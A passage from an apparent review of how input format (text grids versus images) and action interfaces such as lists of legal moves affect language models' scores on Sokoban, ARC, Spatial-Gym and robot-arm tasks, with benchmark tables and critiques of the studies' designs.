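Text raised success by between 9.6 and 50.7 points in 12 of the 16 pairs and changed it by at most 1.3 points in the other four. The pair with Claude Opus 5 in both roles scored highest in each format and still gained almost ten points from text. The figures combine the two games, so any difference between Sokoban and MiniGrid would not show.

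Li and colleagues also measured how much a model's reading of the same observation varies. They collected eight replies from each role to each of 300 fixed observations. The table shows the percentage of cases in which two reports from the same role differed in at least one field. These disagreements are about what is on the board, not which move to make.

| Model | Planner, images | Planner, text | Actor, images | Actor, text |
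|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 25.8 | 4.8 | 29.1 | 11.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35.4 | 6.4 | 41.5 | 9.7 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 83.0 | 35.8 | 78.6 | 59.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 96.5 | 43.5 | 94.3 | 51.9 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 93.7 | 72.5 | 92.4 | 86.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 73.7 | 79.7 | 64.9 | 84.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61.8 | 81.8 | 56.4 | 41.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 74.4 | 82.3 | 80.5 | 66.1 |

When GPT-5.6 Sol received the same picture twice in the planner role, its two reports differed 35% of the time, compared with 6% for text. Two attempts at one level can therefore differ because the model interpreted the picture differently each time, even if its planning is sound. The Qwen3-VL models were no more consistent with text than with images, and the 32B version was less consistent with text in both roles.

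When Qwen3-VL-8B was the planner, its answers were consistent more often with pictures than with text, but only 2.6% of its reports from pictures during actual play were correct.

### Why the gap changes direction

The simplest explanation is that a model scores higher in whichever format it reads more accurately, as long as it can solve the puzzle after reading the board. The results for the 16 pairs fit this explanation well. In the 12 pairs where text raised success substantially, the actor's reports were also more accurate with text. In the other four, the reports were slightly less accurate with text, and success hardly changed.

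Kimi K3 fits this pattern less well. When it played both roles, its success almost doubled with text, but its reports as actor improved by only six points. The Sokoban reports cover only the numbers of boxes and targets and the four cells around the player, so a model could get them right and still misplace a box elsewhere.

This pattern is a correlation, but Li and colleagues tested the causal link in another experiment. They held a Sokoban observation and a feasible short-term goal fixed, and gave GPT-5.6 Terra some relevant facts about the board in words. Its first move then brought it closer to the goal 90% of the time, up from 39%. With random values in place of the facts, the figure was 59%, so the extra text alone explains some of the gain but not most of it. However, Claude Opus 5 wrote the facts, and its choice of which ones were relevant may have passed on some of its judgement.

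A puzzle that isn't on a grid gave a similar result. In *MENTISOCULI*, Zeller, Wiedemer and colleagues (2026) used a version of Rush Hour, in which the player moves cars out of the way to free a red one. The cars stand at odd angles so that a short description can't capture the layout. Zeller and colleagues still wrote out the whole layout, giving each car's position, size, orientation and direction of travel as numbers.

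Given these numbers, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1 did about as well as people did with the picture. Given the picture, both models did far worse than people. People would find the numbers very cumbersome, which fits Larkin and Simon's argument that how easy a format is to use depends on the reader.

Reading accuracy would also explain the result on Matchstick Equation, where the characters were probably harder to read than the picture. It explains the iVISPAR results less well. When models played from text, extra shapes hurt their performance relatively little, so they could probably locate the shapes. They had trouble with long solutions, which suggests that they lost track of the plan. A picture may make it easier to compare the current board with the goal after each move.

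The iVISPAR prompt includes an instruction to end each reply with a list of the objects' coordinates. Comparing those lists with the true positions, separately for 2D pictures and text, would show whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet read the board better from pictures, or read both equally well but planned better with pictures.

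## Reading a grid versus reasoning about it: ARC puzzles

It is often hard to tell why a model failed at a game such as Sokoban. The puzzles of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet published in 2019, are easier to diagnose because they have no turns. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids that follow the same unstated rule, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. Grids have at most 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colours, which text versions write as the digits 0 to 9. The main collections are ARC-AGI-1 and the harder ARC-AGI-2. (ARC-AGI-3 consists of interactive games.)

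Here is a small invented example.

```
example 1             example 2             test
input      output     input      output     input
3 3 0 0    3 3 0 0    1 0 0 0    0 0 0 0    0 0 0 5
3 3 0 0    3 3 0 0    0 0 4 4    0 0 4 4    2 2 0 0
0 0 0 2    0 0 0 0    0 0 4 4    0 0 4 4    2 2 0 0
```

The intended rule is to keep the larger block and erase the other. A solver who knows this but places the block one column too far right gets the puzzle wrong, because only an exact match counts. The rule "keep the highest number" also fits both examples, but it would wrongly keep the 5 on the test grid. If the test grid had a block of fives and a single 2, the wrong rule would give the right answer. Researchers can catch both cases by asking for the rule as well as the output grid.

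### ConceptARC as digits and as pictures

In *Do AI Models Perform Human-Like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave models the 480 puzzles of ConceptARC, which are built around 16 simple ideas such as "inside and outside", as text and as images. In the text condition, the model received rows of digits. In the image condition, it received one picture of the three example pairs and another of the test grid. In both conditions, the model replied with a rule in words and a grid in digits, so a model working from pictures also had to turn colours into numbers.

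The table gives the percentage of output grids that were correct on the first attempt. The OpenAI models ran at medium reasoning effort, and the other two had a budget of 16,000 reasoning tokens.

| Model | Text | Images | Text, with Python | Images, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1 | 5.6 | 75.6 | 29.2 |
| o4-mini | 70.8 | 8.1 | 77.7 | 25.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 4.2 | 60.4 | 5.8 |
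| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2 | 5.2 | 55.0 | 6.9 |

People who saw the puzzles as pictures and drew their answers in an editing tool got 73% right. o3 did slightly better than people when given text and far worse when given pictures, with a difference of 71.5 points between its two scores.

More reasoning helped with text but hardly with pictures. Raising o3's reasoning effort from low to medium increased its score with text from 68.3% to 77.1%, while its score with pictures went from 6.7% to 5.6%. Giving the two OpenAI models Python improved their scores with pictures much more than extra reasoning did. Models often misjudged how many rows and columns a picture had, which rules out an exact match, but with Python they could measure the picture using computer-vision libraries. The picture scores with Python therefore partly measure programming ability.

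### Right answers from wrong rules, and the reverse

Beger and colleagues also graded each rule by hand as incorrect, correct but unintended (it fits the examples but misses the idea behind the puzzle), or correct and intended. The next table compares o3's correct grids with its correct and intended rules, both as percentages of all 480 puzzles.

| o3's setting | Correct grids, text | Intended rules, text | Correct grids, images | Intended rules, images |
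|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low effort | 68.3 | 53.6 | 6.7 | 30.8 |
| Medium effort | 77.1 | 54.6 | 5.6 | 30.4 |
| Low effort, with Python | 67.9 | 47.9 | 18.1 | 37.7 |
| Medium effort, with Python | 75.6 | 57.1 | 29.2 | 39.0 |

When o3 was given the puzzles as text, its accuracy overstated how well it found the intended ideas. At medium effort with Python, about 28% of its correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule. For people the figure was 8%, although about a fifth of the rules behind their correct answers were missing or too unclear to grade. In one puzzle, the idea was to extract a shape from a patterned background. o3 instead looked for the one colour absent from both the first row and the first column, a rule that happened to fit the examples.

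Digits also allow shortcuts that colours don't, because they have an order that is irrelevant to the puzzle. Green is 3 and red is 2, so a model reading text can treat green as "greater" than red, and some of the rules relied on such comparisons.

With pictures, accuracy has the opposite bias and understates how often o3 found the intended rule. At medium effort without Python, o3 solved 5.6% of the puzzles but stated the intended rule for 30.4%. When it had the intended rule, it produced the correct grid 97% of the time from text and only 10% of the time from pictures. Pictures also made the rule harder to find. The rule o3 stated was incorrect for 63.4% of puzzles with pictures and 17.1% with text.

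As Beger and colleagues acknowledge, a stated rule may not describe how the model reached its answer. It is still useful evidence in the image condition, because a model that states the intended rule must have processed much of the picture correctly.

### Nine encodings of one grid

Wen, Wang and Bilal (2025), in *How Modality Shapes Perception and Reasoning*, tested reading without any puzzle-solving by asking a model, mainly Gemini 2.5 Pro, to describe a grid in detail and checking the description against the actual cells. They took one grid from each of five ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and presented it in nine encodings. The four text encodings were unspaced rows of digits, unspaced columns, rows with spaces between the digits, and JSON (nested lists with brackets and commas). The other five were images of different sizes, with a spreadsheet-style label such as P11 printed in every non-empty cell.

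A second model extracted the claims from each description. For every important feature of the grid, such as a dot or a frame, Wen and colleagues computed

discrepancy = (cells missed + cells wrongly added) / cells in the feature

perception score = 100 − the sum of (weight × discrepancy) over all features

where the weight reflects how much the feature matters for solving the puzzle. In one puzzle each coloured dot has a weight of 15. Leaving out a dot costs 15 points. Reporting it one column off costs 30 under this formula, since one cell is missing and another is wrong. (The published scores may not always follow the formula. With unspaced columns, the model put two of these dots one row off and still scored 70, which fits a cost of 15 each.) Scores can go far below zero when a description includes many cells that aren't part of a feature.

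The table shows the scores for the puzzle with the dots and for a large mosaic with a hole in it, followed by averages computed from the published scores.

| Encoding | Dots | Mosaic | Average, all five | Average without the mosaic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unspaced rows | 60.6 | 5.0 | 70.6 | 87.0 |
| Unspaced columns | 70.0 | 21.7 | 78.3 | 92.5 |
| Spaced rows | 87.3 | −11.7 | 73.5 | 94.7 |
| JSON | 100.0 | 30.0 | 86.0 | 100.0 |
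| Image, 14 pixels per cell | 49.2 | −21.7 | 48.5 | 66.0 |
| Image, 15 pixels per cell | 52.6 | 50.0 | 55.8 | 57.2 |
| Image, 16 pixels per cell | 45.7 | −66.1 | 42.7 | 69.9 |
| Image, 17 pixels per cell | 68.1 | −132.8 | 46.3 | 91.1 |
| Image, 768 by 768 pixels | 70.0 | 6.1 | 60.2 | 73.8 |
| Image, 24 pixels per cell, first run | 100.0 | −32.8 | 51.4 | 72.5 |
| Image, 24 pixels per cell, second run | 85.0 | 45.0 | 55.3 | 57.8 |

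Text did better than images on average, but one mosaic accounts for much of the difference. Without it, images with 17 pixels per cell scored about as well as unspaced columns.

The errors with text depended on whether the grid was written out by rows or by columns. With unspaced rows, the model placed a dot at Q11 instead of P11, one column off. With unspaced columns, it got the column right but put dots in row 1 that belonged in row 2. This would be expected if the model counts well between labels but poorly within an unbroken run of digits. With small pictures, it described single cells as blocks of two or four, and the printed labels sometimes changed the colour it reported from teal to yellow.

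Wen and colleagues attribute many of the image errors to the vision encoder's patches. They assume Gemini's patches are 16 pixels wide and recommend about one and a half patches per cell, or 24 pixels, so that important features don't line up with patch borders. The evidence for that number is weak. They ran the 24-pixel version twice, and its score on the mosaic went from −32.8 to 45.0 although the picture was the same. The Grid2Matrix experiments are also evidence against the recommendation, because a cell's colour was easier to recover when no patch edge crossed it. Image size clearly matters, but with one run per size on five grids, much of the variation in the table could be chance.

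Wen and colleagues note that they tested perception with only one format at a time. The gain of about 8 perception points reported in their abstract as a benefit of combining formats is really JSON's lead over unspaced columns (86.0 against 78.3), according to a footnote. They did test combinations on solving the puzzle with the dots. The model wrote instructions and then followed them, and the score was the share of cells it got right. The median was 0.69 with rows, columns, JSON and a picture together, compared with 0.54 for JSON alone and 0.42 for the picture alone. Rows, columns and JSON without a picture also did well, so it's unclear how much the picture added. More formats weren't always better. Rows and columns together reached only 0.33, although one badly mistaken set of instructions produced about half of those results.

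### Stating a rule from pictures and applying it from text

The ConceptARC results suggest that pictures hurt performance most when a model has to write out the answer. Zhang, Zang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Think Visually, Reason Textually*. The model stated a rule from the examples and then applied it in a separate step, with the format changed between the two. The table gives the percentage of 400 ARC-AGI-1 puzzles solved.

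| Model | Rule from text, applied in text | Rule from images, applied in text | Rule from images, applied in images |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10.5 | 13.5 | 6.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35.25 | 38.75 | 23.75 |
| o4-mini | 42.5 | 45.5 | 25.0 |

Pictures improved the first step by 3.2 points on average, but using them for the second step lowered the score by 14.3 points. (The paper's running text gives 15.0 and slightly different figures for Gemini.) Zhang, Zang and colleagues conclude that pictures are better for seeing overall patterns and text is better for working cell by cell. In one example, GPT-4o inferred from text that it should choose the most frequent number, but correctly inferred from pictures that it should keep the large connected blocks.

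The second result is convincing because the drop is large and appears in all three models. The first is weaker, since 3.2 points is about 13 puzzles out of 400. It also seems to conflict with ConceptARC, where o3 stated the intended rule much more often from text than from images. The difference may come from how the studies judged a rule. Beger and colleagues read the rules themselves, while Zhang, Zang and colleagues checked whether the same model could reach the right answer with the rule. In that second step, the model received the examples again as text and could correct a rule that was slightly off. The gain may therefore come from having the examples in both formats rather than from pictures being better for finding rules. Withholding the examples in the second step would separate these explanations.

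Models also checked their work better when they reviewed it in another format. Over three rounds of review, GPT-4o's score rose from 8.25% to 8.75% when it saw its answers as text and to 12.0% when it saw them as pictures. For o4-mini, the score rose from 42.25% to 43.25% with text and to 44.75% with pictures.

### "Text" is not one condition

Most studies that compare text with images use one kind of text. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) compared nine ways of writing a grid to choose the text format for its solver, which had the top verified score on ARC-AGI-2 when its results came out. The nine were digits separated by spaces, commas, semicolons or vertical bars; XML tags; Python lists; lists of coordinates; symbols; and binary masks (such as a separate grid of zeros and ones for each colour). Comma-separated rows did best, and a poor choice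 lowered performance by around 10% relative to them. Coordinate lists and binary masks did substantially worse than that.

Land ran this comparison during development, on earlier models than those in the final solver, and gives no score for each format, so the 10% is a rough guide. Land describes the worst formats as hard for a language model to produce. A coordinate list contains the same information as the rows, but a model that answers with one has to work out the position of every cell. So the encoding affects writing the answer as well as reading the question. Coordinates can be hard to read too. In *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), a format that gave coordinates but not the relations between objects scored 3 of 28 points for scene understanding on the opening screens of two ARC-AGI-3 games.

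The choice of text format can even reverse a comparison with images. On the puzzle with the dots, with the model and grid unchanged, JSON scored about 32 points higher than the picture with 17 pixels per cell, while unspaced rows scored about 7 points lower than the same picture.

No format seems to be best everywhere. Wen and colleagues found JSON the easiest to read but didn't test comma-separated rows, while Land preferred those rows to Python lists, which look almost the same as JSON. Results also vary with how images are drawn. Land's solver used slightly distorted drawings of the grids because exact ones had done worse in early tests, possibly by leading the models to go through the cells one by one.

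### Were the failures failures of perception?

Some researchers have concluded that ARC mostly measured how well models read grids. In *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o describe each picture in words before it tried to solve the puzzle. On Mini-ARC, a set of smaller puzzles, this raised its score from 8.05% to 20.13%. The model described each picture separately, so the descriptions couldn't give away the rule. The researchers then inspected 50 puzzles by hand and traced 39 of GPT-4o's 44 original failures to misreading.

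That count overstates the role of perception, because each failure was counted under its first mistake. A model that misreads an example may also be unable to infer the rule, but this second problem only shows up once it reads the example correctly. With the descriptions, misreadings on those 50 puzzles fell from 39 to 24. Correct answers rose by only 7, while reasoning errors rose from 5 to 13. So GPT-4o still couldn't solve roughly half of the puzzles it no longer misread.

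Just after OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, the blogger anokas, in *LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI*, sorted the public ARC puzzles by the total number of cells in their examples. Models before o3 did well on small puzzles and struggled above about 512 cells, while o3 could handle up to perhaps 4,096. Most puzzles have around 1,000 cells, so a model that can handle slightly larger grids can solve many more puzzles. People's success hardly depended on size, which suggests that the larger puzzles didn't have harder rules.

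In a more direct test, anokas took 39 puzzles that o1-mini had just solved and doubled every row and column. The model solved 8 of the enlarged versions. Some of that drop would have happened anyway, because o1-mini's answers vary from run to run. It had earlier solved 57 puzzles, and solved only these 39 again when retested. At that rate, it would have solved about 27 of the 39 if they had been repeated at their original size, so most of the drop came from the enlargement.

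This effect involves more than perception, though. An enlarged puzzle has four times as many cells to read, and the model must also transform and write out four times as many without error. In several of its failures, o3 had the right idea but skipped a row or produced a grid of the wrong size. Enlarging a puzzle can also change it slightly, since a rule about single cells becomes a rule about blocks of four.

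Grid size no longer stops the strongest models. In November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* page listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2. The average person scores 76% and 60%, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). These scores don't show whether older models lacked the ability to read the grid accurately or to find the right rule, because a correct answer requires both.

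Models in the middle of the table are more informative. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 89.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 61.3% on ARC-AGI-2, and Reflection's Beam 1.0 scored 74.0% and 23.5%. The two collections share a format, so a model that can read one should be able to read much of the other. The grids in ARC-AGI-2 may be larger or more crowded, and only a comparison matched for size would show whether the lower scores come from reading or reasoning. But people also find ARC-AGI-2 harder, which suggests that its rules are part of the difficulty.

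Some of the failures in Land's records have little to do with reading the grid. In one puzzle, a legend shows which colour each symbol stands for, and in the test grid the legend is reversed. Every model that tried the puzzle assumed the legend worked as before. Many of the puzzles that the solver got wrong in all 29 attempts needed a long chain of steps, such as reading a legend of directions and then simulating movement around obstacles.

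The puzzle with the dots also shows that reading a grid correctly isn't enough to solve a puzzle. Gemini 2.5 Pro described the puzzle's first grid perfectly from JSON, yet the median attempt with JSON got only 54% of the cells right. In Land's run, with newer models, none of the 8 text attempts or 10 image attempts solved either of the puzzle's two test grids, but each grid was solved by some of the 11 attempts that wrote a program. The solution involves following the edge of an irregular region, and a program can do this while keeping exact track of the position.

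Strong ARC systems now commonly use programs. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, reached 87.22 on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard with agents that write and test programs, using an open model on four modest graphics cards. When a program transforms the grid, the model does not have to copy hundreds of cells without a mistake, which is the step where o3 and o4-mini did much worse with pictures. A comparison of text and images would therefore need to give both conditions the same access to code.

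## Offering only legal moves: Spatial-Gym

The comparisons so far mostly changed what the model saw. Changing how it answers can also change its score, because writing out a whole solution allows errors that choosing one move at a time doesn't. *Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!* (Kaesberg, Yang and colleagues, April 2026) introduced Spatial-Gym, an environment for comparing both ways of answering on the same puzzles.

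### The puzzles and the two ways of answering

The puzzles come from *SPaRC* (Kaesberg, Wahle and colleagues, 2025), a dataset based on the video game *The Witness*. The player draws a line along the sides of a board's cells, from a start point to an exit, without touching the same point twice. The line divides the board into regions and must meet conditions set by seven kinds of symbols.

| Symbol | Condition |
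|---|---|
| Dot | The line must pass through it |
| Gap | The line can't pass through it |
| Stone | All stones in a region must have the same colour |
| Star | Each star must share its region with exactly one other symbol of its colour |
| Triangles | The line must touch as many sides of the cell as there are triangles |
| Polyomino (a Tetris-like shape) | The region must have exactly that shape |
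| Ylop (a hollow shape) | Its shape is subtracted from the polyominoes in its region |

The test set has 500 puzzles on boards with two to six cells along each side. In the one-reply condition, the model receives a text grid and writes the whole path as a list of coordinates. In the step-by-step condition, the model receives an updated grid, its current position and a list of legal moves, such as [1=UP, 3=DOWN], and picks one move each turn. The list leaves out moves that would leave the board, enter a cell or a gap, or return to a point already on the line. An episode ends at the exit, at a dead end or after 100 steps.

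The table gives the percentage of puzzles each of the eight models solved. In the last column, the models played step by step and could also undo moves.

| Model | One reply | Step by step | Change | Step by step, with undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 21.6 | 16.0 | −5.6 | 10.2 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 16.2 | 11.4 | −4.8 | 9.6 |
| Nemotron 49B | 11.4 | 11.0 | −0.4 | 11.2 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 5.2 | 10.6 | +5.4 | 9.6 |
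| R1 Distill 32B | 3.6 | 5.2 | +1.6 | 6.8 |
| Magistral Small | 1.6 | 2.6 | +1.0 | 5.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.8 | 4.0 | +3.2 | 5.0 |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 0.4 | 2.7 | +2.3 | 3.8 |

Step-by-step play lowered the scores of the two strongest models and raised those of the five weakest. The paper's text reports gains of 2.3 to 5.4 points, but its tables show smaller gains for R1 Distill and Magistral. With 500 puzzles, the two large losses are a little over two standard errors, while the gains of R1 Distill and Magistral are about one standard error.

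Qwen 3 32B gained the most from working step by step, but its one-reply score was oddly low. In one reply, the smaller Qwen 3 14B solved 12.6% of the puzzles, more than twice as many as the 32B model. Step by step, the 14B model solved 10.2% and the 32B model 10.6%. The larger model therefore looks much worse than the smaller one or about equal to it, depending on the interface.

### What counts as a formatting error

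Kaesberg and colleagues attribute the gains to the list of legal moves ruling out formatting errors, which they say caused over half of the failures in the one-reply version. These errors include invalid paths, which they defined in the SPaRC study as paths that started or ended in the wrong place, had a break, crossed themselves or ran through the inside of a cell. A break may only mean that the model skipped a coordinate when writing out its answer, but a path through a cell could also come from misreading the grid or forgetting a rule.

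OpenAI's o4-mini, the best model in the SPaRC study, gave an invalid path for 59.2% of the puzzles, and 51.2% of its paths ran through a cell. When the researchers stated the path rules more explicitly, the share of paths that ran through a cell fell to 29.0%, and the share of puzzles solved rose from 15.8% to 21.0%. The list of legal moves therefore spares the model from having to apply some of the path rules itself, in addition to fixing the format of its answers.

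The gains from step-by-step play could also come from redrawing the board after every move. Step-by-step play provides both a redrawn board and a list of legal moves, and Spatial-Gym has no condition with only one of them. Redrawing the board while letting the model choose from all four directions, and rejecting illegal choices, would separate the two effects. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) varied only the list, in tic-tac-toe, and reports that a fine-tuned model's average return fell from 0.75 to 0.45 when the prompt no longer listed the legal moves.

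Listing the legal moves can help a model make legal moves more often without improving its choice of moves. In *ChessArena* (2025), Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking gave a legal move 97.6% of the time with the list and 74.4% without it. Most of the difference came from replies that the harness couldn't parse, which the list may have reduced by showing how to write each move. The model's rate of top moves was 51.4% in both conditions.

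The strongest current models may need little such help. In *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles* (2026), Astra, Fable 5 and Opus 5.5 each wrote 960 complete plans, all of which reached the goal without an illegal move. Only 33 of Claude Haiku 4.5's 422 failed plans contained an illegal move. Sliding puzzles have simpler rules than Spatial-Gym's puzzles, so the same models might still make illegal moves in Spatial-Gym.

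### Why the stronger models lost points

Kaesberg and colleagues offer three explanations for the losses. Choosing a single move may make the model focus on the next step instead of the whole route. Reasoning at length over many turns may cause problems with long contexts. The puzzles may also have been in the training data (contamination), in which case a model could have memorised solutions in the original format and been unable to use them in another.

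The data don't isolate any of these. Paths got shorter in step-by-step play, from an average of 19.8 steps to 14.7 for GPT-OSS 120B. This fits the idea that the model heads for the exit and neglects the detours the symbols require. But dead ends also cut paths short, and GPT-OSS failed to reach the exit in about 15% of episodes.

The argument for contamination is that the two strongest models lost points with each step away from the original format. GPT-OSS fell from 21.6% to 16.0%, and then to 10.2% with undo. But difficulty with long step-by-step play could produce the same pattern. A better test would use new puzzles, which the SPaRC generator makes automatically. If GPT-OSS did equally well on them in one reply, memorised solutions couldn't explain its advantage in that format. Researchers could also check whether each model's training data ended before May 2025, when the puzzles came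 out.

In an episode printed in the paper, GPT-OSS seems to lose its earlier reasoning between turns, which suggests a more mundane cause for the drop in performance. On the first turn, it worked out a correct five-move path to the exit. On the second, it was unsure where its line had started and planned the whole route again. Losing the plan would hurt a model that plans well more than one that plans badly. Carrying the plan forward from turn to turn would show how much of the drop this explains.

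The prompts may differ too. SPaRC's default prompt includes a solved example, which raised o4-mini's score from 12.6% to 15.8%. The step-by-step prompt has none. If the one-reply condition kept the default prompt, some of the drop in score attributed to playing step by step is due to the missing example.

A compromise is to let the model give several moves at a time. Zhang, Tan and colleagues, whose maze and Sokoban results appeared earlier, compared whole plans with play of up to three moves per turn, using both text and images. That design can show whether the drop in performance from playing in short steps depends on the observation format.

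### What a list of legal moves gives away

Suppose that two of the four directions are legal at every turn. A player who picks directions at random has a 1 in 2 chance of making a legal move, so the chance of making 20 in a row is

(1/2)^20 = 1/1,048,576

or about one in a million. If the harness shows only the two legal directions, the same random player makes 20 legal moves in a row every time. It has learned nothing about the board, so a low rate of illegal moves in this condition is no evidence of skill.

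The list also makes correct solutions more likely by chance. If there are k₁ legal moves on the first turn, k₂ on the second and so on, a random player follows one particular path of T moves with probability

with the list: 1 / (k₁ × k₂ × … × k_T)

with all four directions: 1 / 4^T

In the printed GPT-OSS episode, the five lists of legal moves had 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1 entries. A player choosing at random from those lists would follow the model's winning path 1 time in 4, compared with 1 time in 1,024 if it chose from all four directions at every step.

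Lists with a single legal move are common in Spatial-Gym because the grid has a position at every corner and another at the middle of every side. The line therefore needs two moves to get from one corner to the next, and halfway along a side the only legal move is to keep going. When undo is off, roughly every second move requires no decision.

Kaesberg and colleagues gave a random player the same lists, and it solved 2.4% of the puzzles. They also ran A*, an algorithm that here finds the shortest route to the exit and ignores every symbol except gaps, and it solved 6.4%.

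Qwen 3 0.6B rose from 0.4% to 2.7% and Magistral rose to 2.6%, but both scores are only about the level of random play. Four of the eight models did worse than A*. A random player would score close to zero in the one-reply condition. Subtracting chance from both scores is crude, but it turns the gains of R1 Distill, Magistral and Qwen 3 0.6B into small losses. It also shrinks Gemma's gain from 3.2 points to 0.8 and Qwen 3 32B's from 5.4 to 3.0, and it increases GPT-OSS's loss from 5.6 to 8.0.

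A chance baseline therefore has to choose from the same options as the model, and its illegal moves have to be handled the same way. If an illegal move ends the game, a player choosing randomly among four directions almost never gets far. If an illegal move only uses up a turn, the random player wanders just as it would when choosing from a list of legal moves, but takes about twice as many turns when half the directions are legal.

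In *Legal Is Not Good* (2026), small language models restricted to legal moves played a new strategy game worse than a random player choosing from the same moves. Two of the models often ended their turns early, taking 0.9 and 0.4 actions per turn while the random player took 2.8. Without the random player for comparison, the models might have seemed competent because all their moves were legal.

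Lists of legal moves also reveal facts about the state. On the five-by-five board with the key and the door, an agent standing just left of the locked door would see that "right" was missing from its list. It could infer that the way was blocked without reading the grid, and it couldn't waste a move by forgetting the rule about the key. *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents* (2026) reports that a fixed search routine that learns one fact about each container can solve the household tasks of ALFWorld, which are in prose, and that the list of available actions supplies that fact by itself.

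### Allowing moves to be undone

Undo lets a player that reaches a dead end back up along its line and try another route. With it, every model reached the exit more often. R1 Distill's rate rose from 50% to 88% and GPT-OSS's from 85% to 94%. But GPT-OSS solved fewer puzzles, because more of its lines reached the exit without meeting the symbols' conditions.

The models that gained the most from undo were among the weakest, and they used it heavily. Magistral took a median of about 2.2 steps for each step in its final path, compared with about 1.2 for GPT-OSS. Kaesberg and colleagues argue that models used undo to shorten their paths, which made them play more like A*. This would raise scores below A*'s 6.4% and lower scores above it. Seven of the eight models fit that pattern (the exception, Nemotron, gained 0.2 points), but most of the changes are small enough that they could be due to chance.

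The random player's 2.4% doesn't apply when undo is allowed, because undo adds a move to the list and would let a random player back out of dead ends. That player would presumably reach the exit more often and solve more puzzles by luck. The four weakest models gained between 1.0 and 2.7 points from undo, but without a score for a random player with undo, it's unclear whether any of that gain reflects better play.

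### Separating the model from the format

Kaesberg and colleagues also tested pictures, using two models from the same family in step-by-step play.

| Model | Board shown as | Puzzles solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Text | 10.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Text | 10.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Images | 2.8 |

The first and last rows differ by 7.8 points, but both the model and the format changed between them. Training a vision-language model to handle images might have made it worse at planning, and it would then score lower even if it read the pictures perfectly. The middle row rules this out as the main cause. Changing the model while keeping the text lowered the score by 0.4 points. Changing the format while keeping the model lowered it by 7.4 points, which is the text-image gap.

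With images, the model scored 2.8%, about the same as the random player. According to the paper's appendix, the picture replaced the text grid, but the model still got its position and the legal moves in words. The main text instead describes the images as an addition to the text, which would make this a test like BALROG's. Because the legal moves were listed in words, the model could avoid illegal ones without looking at the picture, so its score may be very weak evidence of what it saw.

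A mismatch in the printed prompts may also have lowered that score. The instructions for the image condition number the moves 0 for up, 1 for right, 2 for down and 3 for left. The message sent each turn uses 0 for right, 1 for up, 2 for left and 3 for down, as does the software package on PyPI's *Spatial-Gym* page. A model that followed the instructions and replied with a number would have gone the wrong way or picked an illegal move. The effect may have been small, because a model could avoid the error by using the list in each message or by naming the direction. Only the logs of the model's replies would show how often the error occurred.

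The way the board is drawn also affects the score. Kaesberg, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Visual Prompting All You Need?*, gave newer models the same 500 puzzles in August 2026 and asked for the whole path in one reply. Qwen 3.5 397B solved 14.4% from the plain picture and 38.0% from text. Marking the start and exit with the letters S and E raised the picture score to 32.6%. With coordinates in every cell and words in place of the symbols, the picture score reached 48.4%, about ten points above text. But an empty margin around the board lowered it to 4.4%, apparently because the model counted the margin as part of the grid.

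Those results suggest one reason for the low image score in Spatial-Gym. On the plain picture, Qwen 3.5 397B recognised the exit only 48% of the time. The Spatial-Gym prompt gave the current position in words but not the exit, so the model had to find the exit in the picture. When it couldn't, a list of legal moves was little help.

People solved 98% of a sample of 100 puzzles, where a puzzle counted as solved if at least two of the three people who tried it succeeded. Kaesberg and colleagues compare this with GPT-OSS's 16.0% to get a gap of 82 points, but the people saw drawings and used a graphical interface, while GPT-OSS worked from text. Qwen3-VL-32B received the same drawings as the people and scored 95 points lower than the people did, so the gap between people and models also depends on which format the models receive.

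## What the actions are called and how many are listed

Spatial-Gym's step-by-step condition changed several things at once, including the list of legal moves. Other experiments have changed little besides the action vocabulary or the options listed in the prompt. Some used grids, and others used a robot arm or text games.

### Names and definitions

*Show-Harness* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested action names and definitions separately on a robot arm, with no grid. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro looked at camera images and chose small movements such as MV_LEFT or MV_DOWN to put a block or a banana on a plate. The researchers either kept the names of the six movements or replaced them with arbitrary symbols, and either included or left out a written definition of each movement. They ran 20 trials of each of the four combinations.

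| | With definitions | Without definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful names | The default | Usable, but less efficient |
| Arbitrary symbols | Nearly as good as the default | 1 success in 20 trials |

In the paper's main tests on the same two tasks, the model succeeded in all 20 trials with the default interface. Chen and colleagues conclude that success depended mostly on the definitions and that meaningful names also helped.

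Under the default prompt, the model should use MV_FWD when the target is near the bottom of the main camera's image and MV_BACK when it is near the top. A model given only the word "forward" might well do the opposite, which may explain why names alone weren't enough. Action names on a grid can be just as ambiguous, since "forward" depends on which way the agent is facing and "up" depends on the coordinate convention.

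When the actions had neither names nor definitions, the model had to try each symbol, compare the images before and after, and write down what it thought the symbol did. It got 23.3% of the meanings right, little better than the 16.7% expected from matching the six symbols to six directions at random.

Identifying all six symbols is logically easy, since five trial moves are enough and the last symbol follows by elimination. The model's main difficulty was therefore probably seeing which way the arm had gone after it moved a few centimetres.

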